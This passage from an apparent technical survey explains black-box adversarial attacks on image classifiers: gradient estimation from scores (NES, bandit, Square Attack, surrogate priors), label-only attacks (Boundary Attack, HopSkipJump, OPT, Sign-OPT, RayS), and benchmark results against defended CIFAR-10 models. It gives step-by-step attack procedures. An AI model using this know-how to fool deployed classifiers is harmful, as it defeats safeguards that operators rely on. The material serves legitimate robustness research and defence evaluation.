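The middle term is the gain from a step of length η, and the last is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. For any positive g · v, a short enough step lowers f. The largest guaranteed fall is (g · v)² / 2L, which is proportional to the squared cosine. By measuring slopes along q perpendicular directions, the attacker can therefore expect q/d of the progress that the exact gradient guarantees. Measuring the slopes takes q queries, so the guaranteed progress per query is the same whether the attacker measures 10 directions before each step or 10,000. Either way, it takes about d slopes to match one exact gradient step.

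This is a worst-case guarantee for smooth functions, and ReLU networks are not perfectly smooth. Actual attacks need far fewer queries. Against Inception v3, the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues used a median of 11,550 queries to cause a targeted error, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one gradient by central differences.

Part of the reason is that an ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, and needs few of them. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave FGSM the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of coordinates and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, a single step made the model misclassify more than 60% of ImageNet images. On a linear model, such a step would lower the margin by a fifth of the maximum on average, because the random signs cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the maximum grows with the number of coordinates, so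 for a large image a fifth of it can be enough to change the prediction.

### Getting more from each query

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is close to optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. When q is much smaller than d, the NES estimate is nearly as well aligned with the true gradient as the least-squares solution, which is the best estimate available from the measured slopes alone. To save queries, the attacker has to guess something about the gradient before measuring it.

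The attacker can reasonably guess that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, divide the image into square tiles, and change all the pixels in a tile together. This reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of k² for tiles k pixels wide. A 50×50 grid of tiles has 7,500 values in three colours, and 100 directions within that space give a cosine of 0.11 instead of 0.02. The tiled pattern can't match the true gradient exactly, so we have to multiply the 0.11 by the cosine between the gradient and its tiled version. Tiling still helps as long as that second cosine is above about 0.17. In *ZOO*, Chen and colleagues similarly enlarged a 32×32 pattern to the full image size. They switched to a finer pattern if progress stalled, and sampled more often from regions where earlier changes had been large.

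Which subspace an attack searches matters more than the subspace's size. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, restricted an attack to randomly chosen subspaces of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Beyond 500 dimensions, adding more made almost no difference to the failure rate or the number of queries. They took this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than the image. The alignment formula gives a simpler explanation. A random subspace of m dimensions captures a share √(m/d) of the gradient, and q directions within it have a cosine of about √(q/m) with the captured part. The product, which is the cosine with the full gradient, is about √(q/d), the same as without the restriction. A random subspace therefore neither helps nor hurts, which fits their finding that it brought little improvement.

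Another guess is that the gradient resembles the one at the previous step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured a cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet images. NES discards its estimate after every step, but their "bandit" attack keeps a running guess v. At each step, the attacker draws a small random vector u and uses one query to test v + u and another to test v − u. The attacker then shifts v towards whichever lowers the margin more, in proportion to the difference between the two margins, and moves the image a short way along v. Each step takes two queries rather than a whole batch. With tiling added, the attack needed two to four times fewer queries than NES.

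### Gradients from a surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute its gradient by backpropagation and use it as a hint about the target's gradient. Even a poor hint helps, because if the two gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, an estimate built from random directions on a 299×299 image would need about 2,700 of them to match that similarity.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, mixed this hint with random search. Each direction their attack tests is

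uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · wᵢ,

where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, wᵢ is a random direction perpendicular to it, and λ sets how much the attacker trusts the surrogate. They derived the best λ from q, d and the cosine α between the two gradients. The attacker can estimate α cheaply, since one query gives the target's slope along v and a few random directions give the length of its gradient. For q = 100 and d = 268,203, their formula sets λ to 1 once α exceeds about 0.027. The attack then returns the surrogate's gradient as its estimate and skips the 100 queries.

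The 2021 method of Cheng and colleagues measures the slope along v separately and adds it to those along q random directions. The expected squared cosine becomes α² + (1 − α²) · q/(d − 1), which is never lower than q/d. A useless surrogate therefore adds one query per step but does no other harm. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker cannot correct a surrogate gradient that points the wrong way. An attacker without a surrogate can use the same method by replacing v with the previous step's gradient estimate.

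*Subspace Attack* relies on surrogates even more heavily, taking its search directions from them instead of drawing them at random. At each step, the attacker picks one of several surrogates, computes its gradient at the current image, and uses two target queries to decide how far to shift the running estimate of the target's gradient in that direction. If the target's gradient lies mostly outside the directions the surrogates supply, the attack gets stuck. Yan and colleagues therefore switched off a random selection of the surrogate's neurons each time, which produces a slightly different gradient. On CIFAR-10, with five surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, this reduced the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3%.

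Better surrogates reduce the number of queries needed. When Yan and colleagues trained surrogates on the target's own 50,000 training images, the average number of queries fell from 392 to 111. But an attacker with those images has more than score access, so we can't attribute the reduction to the scores. The query count also omits the work of training the surrogates. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that this work is considerable for models the size of those used on ImageNet.

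### Searching without a gradient

Andriushchenko and colleagues don't estimate a gradient at all. Their attack makes a random change, keeps it if the margin falls, and otherwise undoes it. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by the full ε, at random.
2. Choose the size of a square. The first squares cover 5% of the image, which is 50×50 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.
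3. Place the square at random. For each colour, pick +ε or −ε and set the change to that value throughout the square.
4. Clip any colour value that has left the valid range, and query the result.
5. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new image. If not, go back to the previous one.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the model misclassifies the image or the query budget runs out.

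The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, at the 10th, 50th and 200th queries and then at longer intervals, until they are about 3 pixels wide.

The same procedure works on the three-coordinate classifier if each "square" is a single coordinate. Suppose the random start raises x₁ and lowers the other two, each by 0.2, which gives a margin of 1.5. Switching x₃ raises the margin to 1.9, so the attacker undoes the switch. Switching x₁ lowers the margin to 0.3, and switching x₂ as well lowers it to −0.5, so the classifier makes an error on the fourth query. A label-only attacker making the same queries would see the correct class on the first three and have no reason to prefer one change to another.

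The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack always changes every coordinate by nearly the maximum allowed, like FGSM, and searches only over the signs. In the ℓ2 version, the coordinates share one perturbation budget, so the attack moves some of it from one window of the image to another.

The squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. Among all shapes with a given number of pixels, a square contains the most complete patches, so it can strongly affect the most filter outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network. The attack needed 401 queries on average when they scattered the changed pixels over the image and chose each sign independently, but 73 when they used squares of uniform colour change. The stripes also matter. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at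 least half of the successful attacks.

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, also searches over signs, but it works through blocks of coordinates from large to small instead of placing them at random. SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, tries a small step forwards and then backwards along one direction at a time. These methods are still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on both, as well as on NES, the bandit attack and Square Attack.

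### What spoils the estimate

All these attacks need the score to change measurably when the input changes a little, but many classifiers are so confident that it hardly changes. In a two-class model with a margin of 20, the larger probability is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as exactly 1. If the attacker lowers the margin to 19, the stored value is still 1. The smaller probability rises from about 2 billionths to 6 billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic can store both values. Chen and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms. The difference between the logarithms of two class probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so an attacker with accurate probabilities can calculate the margin however confident the model is.

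Rounding can destroy this information. If the two-class service reports two decimal places, the attacker sees 1.00 and 0.00 until the margin drops below about 5.3. An attacker with the parameters avoids this problem by reading the logits directly.

When the score does change visibly, rounding still affects the choice of h. If the service rounds f to the nearest multiple of ρ, the difference between two scores can be wrong by up to ρ, and the estimated slope by up to ρ/h. A larger h reduces this error but increases the error from curvature, which is at most ½Lh for a one-sided difference. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at h = √(2ρ/L), where it equals √(2ρL). If the service rounds 100 times more coarsely, the best step is ten times as long and the error bound is ten times as large.

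Rounding the input has a similar effect. The smallest possible change to a colour value in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding would erase the step of 0.0001 used in *ZOO*. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001 for NES, and at that setting about 95% of the values in a perturbed image would round back to their original values.

Random outputs are harder to work around, and some defences add randomness deliberately. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes adding noise to each query, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor. A positive factor leaves the label unchanged, but if it varies between 0.9 and 1.1 from one query to the next, a true margin of 0.7 appears as anything from 0.63 to 0.77. In the three-coordinate example, raising x₁ by 0.001 changes the margin by 0.003, which is too small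 to distinguish from that variation. Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise, but a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many queries. Random search also becomes less reliable, because it sometimes keeps a harmful change that scored well by chance.

An attacker facing noise or rounding can take longer steps, but a long step measures the average slope over a stretch of the function, which may differ from the slope at the starting point. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry treat the step size as a setting to tune for each attack, and tuning it on a paid service also uses up queries. Sometimes, though, a longer step is more informative. Uesato and colleagues attacked a classifier that JPEG-compresses each image before classifying it. The rounding in the compression leaves backpropagation without a usable gradient, but SPSA still found adversarial examples because it compares scores at points a finite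 distance apart.

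## Finding a direction from labels alone

A label-only attacker has no scores to compare, and the label rarely changes when the input changes a little. In the three-coordinate example, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, the original input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) has a margin of 0.7 and lies 0.187 from the decision boundary in the ℓ2 norm. Any change smaller than that leaves the label correct, so the attacker learns nothing about the slope. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes the label as a step function that changes only right next to the boundary.

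Longer random probes help only a little, because in d dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, so a probe of length r moves only about r/√d towards or away from a flat boundary. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at a distance of 1, a typical random probe must be about 388 long to reach it, which is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

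The usual remedy is to start from an input that the model already gets wrong, however little it resembles the original. Random noise often works for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack starts from a picture of the target class. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between this input and the original. The attacker finds that point by binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Ten queries shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length, and 20 shrink it to about a millionth.

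Once the attacker is at the boundary, a tiny probe changes the label about half the time. The attacker uses these probes to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class, then takes a step that way. Next, the attacker searches back towards the original input for a nearer boundary point and repeats the process. The attack succeeds when the distance to the original input falls below the perturbation budget.

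In the example, raising x₂ from 0.2 to 1.2 gives a margin of −1.3, so the model misclassifies the result. The attacker then uses ten more queries to locate the boundary at x₂ = 0.55. From there, the attacker raises x₁, x₂ and x₃ by 0.01, one at a time, and sees "correct", "wrong" and "correct". The margin therefore rises with x₁ and x₃ and falls with x₂. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker needs only these three signs to return to the original input and make the same move as the white-box attacker. This takes 14 queries, not counting the final input.

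### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first method of this kind that worked on large image classifiers. Earlier label-only attacks were limited to simple models, such as the linear and convex-inducing ones that Nelson and colleagues studied. Boundary Attack is a random walk that stays on the misclassified side of the boundary and drifts towards the original image:

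1. Draw a random direction and take a small step sideways, so that the distance to the original stays the same.
2. Query the new point. If the model classifies it correctly, go back and draw again.
3. If the model still gets it wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new point only if the model misclassifies it too.

The attack adjusts its step lengths based on how often these tests succeed. If the boundary is flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the steps should land on the misclassified side. A much lower share suggests that the boundary curves within that length, so the attack shortens the step. If the share is close to half or above, it lengthens the step. It adjusts the inward step similarly, and has converged when that step has shrunk to nearly zero.

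The walk is slow because a random sideways step runs mostly along the boundary. On a 224×224 image, a step of length s typically moves the image only about s/388 farther from the boundary. Late in the attack, when the original lies almost straight across the boundary, the inward step can be only about that long. When the model classifies a sideways step correctly, the opposite step would probably have produced a misclassified image, but the attack doesn't use this information to choose its next direction. Against ResNet-50, the walk took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, although far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see.

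### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put the rejected steps to use. From a boundary point xₜ, their attack sends out B probes of length δ in random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and calculates

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the probe and −1 if it classifies it correctly. A direction that leads to an error counts as it stands, and one that leads to the correct class counts in reverse. This is the score-based estimator with each slope replaced by its sign. In an untargeted attack, the sum tends to point in the direction in which the margin falls.

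Round t of the ℓ2 version works as follows:

1. Search the line between the current misclassified image and the original for the boundary, and stop just on the misclassified side.
2. Send out 100√t probes and calculate v.
3. Step along v by the current distance to the original divided by √t. If the model classifies the result correctly, halve the step until it does not.

The batches grow each round to make the estimate less noisy. The ℓ∞ version steps along the signs of v instead of v, and moves back towards the original by clipping each coordinate.

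The choice of δ has to balance two errors. The first comes from curvature, since a long probe may cross a boundary that bends even though its direction runs the other way. If g is the true gradient at the boundary and L is the greatest rate at which it changes, the cosine between g and the average of many such estimates, ignoring sign, is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖g‖²).

To keep this bound steady as images get larger, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

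The second error arises because binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. Suppose it stops at a distance s on the misclassified side. A typical probe moves only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If s is three times that distance, only about one probe in 740 returns the correct class, and a batch of 100 will probably all return the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ to D/d, where D is the distance to the original before the search, and continue the ℓ2 search until the remaining interval is below D/d^1.5, which equals δ/√d. The point is then no farther from the boundary than a typical probe moves towards or away from it.

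The search reaches this accuracy in only about 1.5 · log₂ d queries, which is 18 for a 32×32 colour image and 26 for a 224×224 one. An attacker who wants to halve δ because the boundary curves sharply needs one more query per search.

At one typical distance from the boundary, the model misclassifies about 84 probes in 100 and classifies the other 16 correctly. HopSkipJump corrects for this imbalance by subtracting the average φ, here 0.68, from each probe's φ value (1 if misclassified, −1 if correct). Each misclassified probe then has a weight of 0.32 and each correctly classified one −1.68, so the rarer result counts about five times as much. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance of the estimate when the split is uneven enough.

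The recipe assumes the attacker can submit very small changes. With D = 10 on a 224×224 image, a probe changes each colour value by about 0.0000002, far too little to survive rounding in an ordinary image file. An attacker who has to submit image files needs much larger probes, which increase the error from curvature.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the steps lead to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle, which is the condition for a shortest perturbation, at least locally. The proof assumes the exact gradient, and they analyse the error of the label-based estimate separately.

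### Measuring distance along a ray

Another family of attacks turns the labels into a continuous quantity. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, define g(θ) as the distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified point in the direction θ. The label jumps as the input moves, but this distance usually changes only slightly when the direction does. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g. In the three-coordinate example, some directions give the following distances:

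| Direction θ | Distance g(θ) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | never reaches the boundary |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.350 |
| (−0.1, 1, 0) | 0.306 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 0.198 |
| (−3, 2, −1) | 0.187 |

The last direction is the reverse of the gradient, and no other reaches the boundary sooner.

The attack, known as OPT, measures its first distance by moving outwards in equal steps until the label changes and then using binary search. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so it starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until it has the boundary between two points, and searches between them. It can then estimate the gradient of g by finite differences, as a score-based attacker does with the margin:

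ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u,

with a random Gaussian direction u and β = 0.005, averaged over 20 directions.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the number of iterations needed to reach a nearly flat point of g grows at most in proportion to d, if g is smooth and the searches are accurate enough. They point out that g can be continuous even if the classifier is not, which let them attack gradient-boosted decision trees. The outputs of these trees change in jumps, so even a white-box attacker has no gradient to follow.

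OPT needs a separate search for each of the 20 directions, and each search takes tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces nearly all of these searches with single queries. If the attacker already knows g(θ), they can go the same distance in the new direction θ + βu and check the label there. The boundary is nearer in the new direction if the label is wrong, and further away if it is correct. In the example, the attacker knows that g = 0.35 along (0, 1, 0) and wants to test (−0.1, 1, 0). The point 0.35 away in that direction is about (0.465, 0.548, 0.1), where the margin is −0.10. The label is wrong, so the attacker knows the new direction is better without having to measure its distance to the boundary, which is 0.306.

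Sign-OPT adds up the random directions, typically 200, each with a plus or minus sign according to its label. It then changes θ and measures the distance along the new direction.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a variant, SVM-OPT, which looks for the shortest vector that agrees with every sign by at least a fixed margin. It performed about as well as the signed sum, because the two vectors would be the same if the random directions were exactly perpendicular, and a few hundred random directions in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular.

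Sign-OPT's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its experimental results. After T rounds with Q directions each, its bound on the gradient of g is √d/√T + d/√Q, up to constant factors. The second term doesn't shrink as the attacker adds rounds, and for a 32×32 colour image and 200 directions, d/√Q is 217. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive a better rate of (ln T)/T for the remaining excess distance, and 1/T² for an idealised version with momentum, but only if g is smooth and convex.

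RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) is an untargeted ℓ∞ attack that doesn't estimate a gradient. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it considers only directions in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. It starts with all plus signs, reverses the signs in one half of the image and then the other, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

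In the three-coordinate example, with single coordinates as blocks, the all-plus direction never reaches the boundary. Reversing x₁ brings the boundary to a distance of 0.175 per coordinate, within the budget of 0.2. Reversing x₂ as well moves the boundary out of reach again, so the attacker undoes that change. Reversing x₃ instead reduces the distance to 0.117, the smallest possible ℓ∞ distance. One query at the current best distance shows whether a reversal helps, and if it does, a binary search finds the new distance. According to Liu and colleagues, RayS uses too many queries on these searches. A successor, ADBA, tests two reversals at the same distance and searches more closely only if both produce errors.

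The blocks are essential on large inputs. Liu and colleagues prove a bound which implies that an attacker drawing random sign patterns for a 32×32 colour image would need about 15 trillion draws to have a 50% chance of finding one whose cosine similarity with the gradient reaches 0.1. Reversing the signs in a block tests many coordinates at once, which works well if neighbouring pixels have gradients of the same sign. If the gradient signs within a block conflict, their effects partly cancel and the attacker learns little.

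### The price of a one-bit answer

A score query can measure the slope along a direction, whereas a label query at the boundary gives only the slope's sign. To see how much this matters, suppose both attackers are on a flat boundary, and let g be the gradient scaled to length 1. Both test the same q random directions uᵢ, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The slope along uᵢ is aᵢ = g · uᵢ.

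The score-based attacker calculates Σ aᵢuᵢ. By the result of Cheng, Wu and Zhu for perpendicular directions, its cosine with g is about

√(q/d).

The label-only attacker calculates Σ sign(aᵢ)uᵢ. This is a sum of q perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its length is √q. Its component along g is Σ |aᵢ|. In many dimensions aᵢ is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and the average size of such a number is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The component is then about q · √(2/(πd)), and dividing by √q gives a cosine of

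√(2q/(πd)).

This is about 80% of the score-based cosine, so the label-only attacker needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many directions to match it. Treating the slopes as equal in size loses little accuracy because most random directions have slopes of broadly similar size. The formula also accounts for the cosine of about 0.02 in *QEBA*, giving 0.021 for that case.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derived the exact expected squared cosine for labels,

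(1/d) · [2(q − 1)/π + 1].

The factor of 1.57 no longer applies at q = d, where the score-based attacker recovers the gradient completely but the label-only attacker's estimate has a cosine of only about 0.80 with it.

Using only signs also loses more information when one direction is much better than the rest. Suppose the attacker adds a surrogate model's gradient to the random directions. With scores, the attacker could see that the slope along it is unusually steep, but with one label per direction, it gets the same weight as any random direction. If the surrogate's gradient matched the target's perfectly and the attacker combined it with 49 random directions, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient would fall from 1 to 1/√50, or about 0.14. Ma and colleagues avoid this by measuring the slope along the surrogate's gradient with binary searches and using single labels only for the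 random directions. A score-based attacker can measure that slope with one extra query.

### What the boundary adds

If the boundary were flat everywhere, the total penalty for having only labels would be small. The gradient would point the same way at every boundary point, so the attacker could combine the answers from all rounds. They would need 1.57 times as many directions as a score-based attacker, plus the queries for the binary searches. In HopSkipJump's first round on a 224×224 image, the search takes 26 queries and the batch of probes takes 100. By the 25th round, the batch has grown to 500, but the search still takes about 26. The coarser answers and the searches would roughly double the queries in the first round and add about two-thirds later on.

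That comparison assumes the score-based attacker uses one query per direction. An attacker who uses central differences, as in the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, needs two. A label-only attacker already on a flat boundary then gets a better direction from the same number of queries, because they know the margin there is zero without using a query.

When a label-only attack needs many times more queries than a score-based one, the route the label-only attacker has to take is a more likely cause than the one-bit answers or the searches, which can't explain most of the difference. The attacker starts from noise or a different picture, far from the original, and follows the boundary inwards. If the boundary curves, the gradient at the early points is a poor guide to the gradient near the original, so the queries made there are largely wasted. A score-based attacker can start at the original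 image and stay within the perturbation budget throughout, so the gradient is likely to change less along the way.

The label-only attacker also must stay at the boundary, which limits the length of each step and makes the attack easier to disrupt. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a region-based classifier, which labels an input by majority vote over random points around it. Its labels were unreliable near the boundary and the search became unstable, so they had to stop searching earlier. A wrong label among 100 probes adds a little noise, but in a binary search it can make the attacker discard the half that contains the boundary. Chen and colleagues say all the label-only attacks they knew of share this weakness, and suggest that a service could exploit it by limiting queries near the boundary or answering "unknown" when the model's confidence is low.

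### Optimisation from comparisons

Optimisation theory had already shown that one-bit answers can be nearly as useful as numbers. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied an algorithm that can only ask which of two points has the lower function value. They proved that it converges at the best rate possible with noisy function values, and that algorithms using such values are unavoidably slower than those using gradients. The same order holds for attackers, who gain more from gradients than from scores or labels.

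The result holds for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so have a single minimum. According to *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026), the method of Jamieson and colleagues also assumes that the function is smooth. The method picks coordinates at random and uses comparisons to find how far to move along each. Two methods with the same rate can still differ by a constant factor, such as 1.57. The theorem concerns noisy values, so it does not directly cover a classifier that returns exact scores.

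A class label also gives less information than a comparison, because it shows only whether the margin is above or below zero, while a comparison shows which of any two points has the larger margin. At the original input of the three-coordinate example, a comparison would show that raising x₁ by 0.001 raises the margin, but the label is "correct" before and after the change. An attacker therefore has to collect labels at the boundary, although comparisons would work anywhere.

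Ray search narrows this difference. Once the attacker has measured g(θ), a single label shows whether g is smaller in another direction, which is a true comparison of two values of g. The theorem still doesn't apply, because g isn't strongly convex. Doubling θ leaves the direction and the distance unchanged, so g is constant along every ray. It can also have more than one minimum. When Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. The theorem therefore supports the calculation that one-bit answers add few queries, but not any estimate of how long an attacker needs to follow a curved boundary.

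If a comparison is right only slightly more often than chance, the optimiser can repeat it and take the majority answer. The number of repetitions needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage over chance, so halving the advantage quadruples the queries. This works only if the errors are independent, as they may be when a defence adds fresh randomness to each query.

### Exact weights and rough directions

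Recovering the weights of the three-coordinate classifier took four scores but up to 36 labels, about 30 of which were used to locate three boundary points. That is up to nine times as many labels as scores, a ratio much larger than 1.57.

The ratio is so high because the attacker wants exact weights, and it grows with the accuracy they want. Each label halves the interval that contains a crossing, so ten labels give about three decimal places. Six decimal places would take about 60 labels for the three points. Four scores would still be enough, because a 32-bit score has roughly seven significant digits.

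An attack seldom needs that accuracy. The 14-query attack learned only the signs of the weights, which is all an ℓ∞ attacker can use. Under ℓ2, the direction (−1, 1, −1) reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.202 instead of 0.187, only 8% further away. The attack used 11 of its 14 queries to find a misclassified input and reach the boundary, and three to find the direction. On a large image, most of the queries go to finding the direction, because the number of queries in a search grows with the logarithm of d, while the number of probes needed for a given cosine grows in proportion to d.

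## Experiments with white-box and score-based attacks on the same models

To compare levels of access fairly, an experimenter has to run every attack on the same models and images with the same perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues did this in their 2019 preprint with 15 attacks and 16 models. Their ℓ∞ results for CIFAR-10 cover eight of the models:

- Res-56 is an ordinary network without a defence.
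- PGD-AT is a product of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. It follows the method of Mądry and colleagues, who made the examples with PGD.
- DeepDefense comes from a training method that penalises the model if small perturbations are enough to fool it.
- TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with a different loss.
- Convex has provable resistance to some changes of up to 2/255.
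- JPEG compresses each image before Res-56 classifies it.
- RSE (random self-ensemble) adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions.
- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) combines three networks whose training encourages them to make different predictions.

BIM took 20 gradient steps on each image, while the score-based attacks could use up to 20,000 queries. The white-box attacks took the defences into account. If a model had no usable gradient, they used an approximate one, and if a model was randomised, they averaged its gradient over the randomness.

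MIM adds momentum to BIM, described earlier, so that each step partly continues the previous ones. DIM does the same but computes the gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat and moves the image toward the nearest point on it. NATTACK, a score-based attack, learns a probability distribution around the original image whose samples are likely to fool the model.

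The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Access | Res-56 | PGD-AT | DeepDefense | TRADES | Convex | JPEG | RSE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 92.6 | 87.3 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 66.3 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 94.1 |
| FGSM | white-box | 21.6 | 56.0 | 9.2 | 60.9 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 |
| BIM | white-box | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 3.2 | 23.5 | 12.2 |
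| MIM | white-box | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 58.1 | 34.9 | 6.1 | 25.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepFool | white-box | 0.0 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 32.9 | 3.1 | 35.9 | 28.7 |
| NES | scores | 0.0 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 79.7 | 12.1 |
| SPSA | scores | 0.0 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 64.9 | 39.7 | 2.1 | 78.7 | 9.7 |
| NATTACK | scores | 0.0 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 2.4 |
| FGSM | transfer | 72.9 | 71.3 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 57.5 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 73.4 |
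| BIM | transfer | 70.3 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 72.2 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| MIM | transfer | 71.5 | 70.4 | 59.4 | 72.2 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| DIM | transfer | 73.3 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 55.3 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 73.4 |

### Where the expected order holds

On the undefended Res-56, BIM and all three score-based attacks reduce accuracy to zero. They appear equally strong only because the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is so large. Dong and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation at which each attack succeeded. The median was 0.002 for BIM and NATTACK, 0.003 for SPSA and 0.004 for NES, all far below the budget. With a budget of 0.003, BIM would therefore make the network misclassify more than half of the images, while NES would do so for fewer than half.

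The score-based attacks could also use up to about 500 times as much computation as BIM. BIM ran for 20 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, which took about as much computation as 40 queries.

The differences between the attacks are clearer on PGD-AT. BIM leaves 48.3% of images correctly classified, NATTACK 48.6%, SPSA 61.1%, NES 65.5% and transferred BIM 70.2%. Since the model classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, these figures correspond to success rates of about 45%, 44%, 30%, 25% and 20%. White-box BIM is the strongest attack, as expected, but NATTACK, the best score-based attack, almost matches it. NES has the same access and query budget as NATTACK but does 17 points worse, so on this model the choice of score-based algorithm matters far more than whether the attacker has scores or gradients.

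Uesato and colleagues had obtained a similar result on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. PGD, a gradient attack, reduced accuracy to 47%, and SPSA, a score-based attack, reduced it to 51%. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

Transfer attacks do much worse than the other attacks on most of these models, but Res-56's 70.3% accuracy against transferred BIM probably makes transfer look weaker than it is. Dong and colleagues used TRADES as the surrogate for every model except TRADES itself, for which they used PGD-AT. They chose these two because adversarial examples from the other models rarely fool them. An ordinary network might be a better surrogate for an undefended target like Res-56. The evaluation guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends starting with a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, though it also suggests trying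 an adversarially trained one.

Transfer attacks can be much weaker than white-box attacks on the same model. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that uses a neural network to clean each image before classification. It had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. When they transferred adversarial examples from the undefended classifier, the defended one kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The cleaning network is differentiable, so they could also run PGD on the whole system, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

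### Where a score-based attack beats BIM

NATTACK leaves a lower accuracy than BIM on four of the eight models. The differences are small on TRADES (55.8% against 56.8%) and Convex (33.1% against 34.3%), and larger on JPEG (0.0% against 3.2%) and ADP (2.4% against 12.2%).

These results are consistent with the argument that more access is at least as good as less, because anyone who has ADP's parameters can run NATTACK on their own copy and also reduce its accuracy to 2.4%. They could also run every attack in the table and keep whichever adversarial example works, so the lowest number in each column is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a white-box attacker. BIM left accuracy at 12.2% because, with these settings, it missed adversarial examples that exist.

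BIM had two disadvantages unrelated to access. One was that it took only 20 steps, while NES and SPSA could take 100 steps, using 200 queries for each, and NATTACK could update its distribution 200 times. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says white-box attacks at this budget may need 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge.

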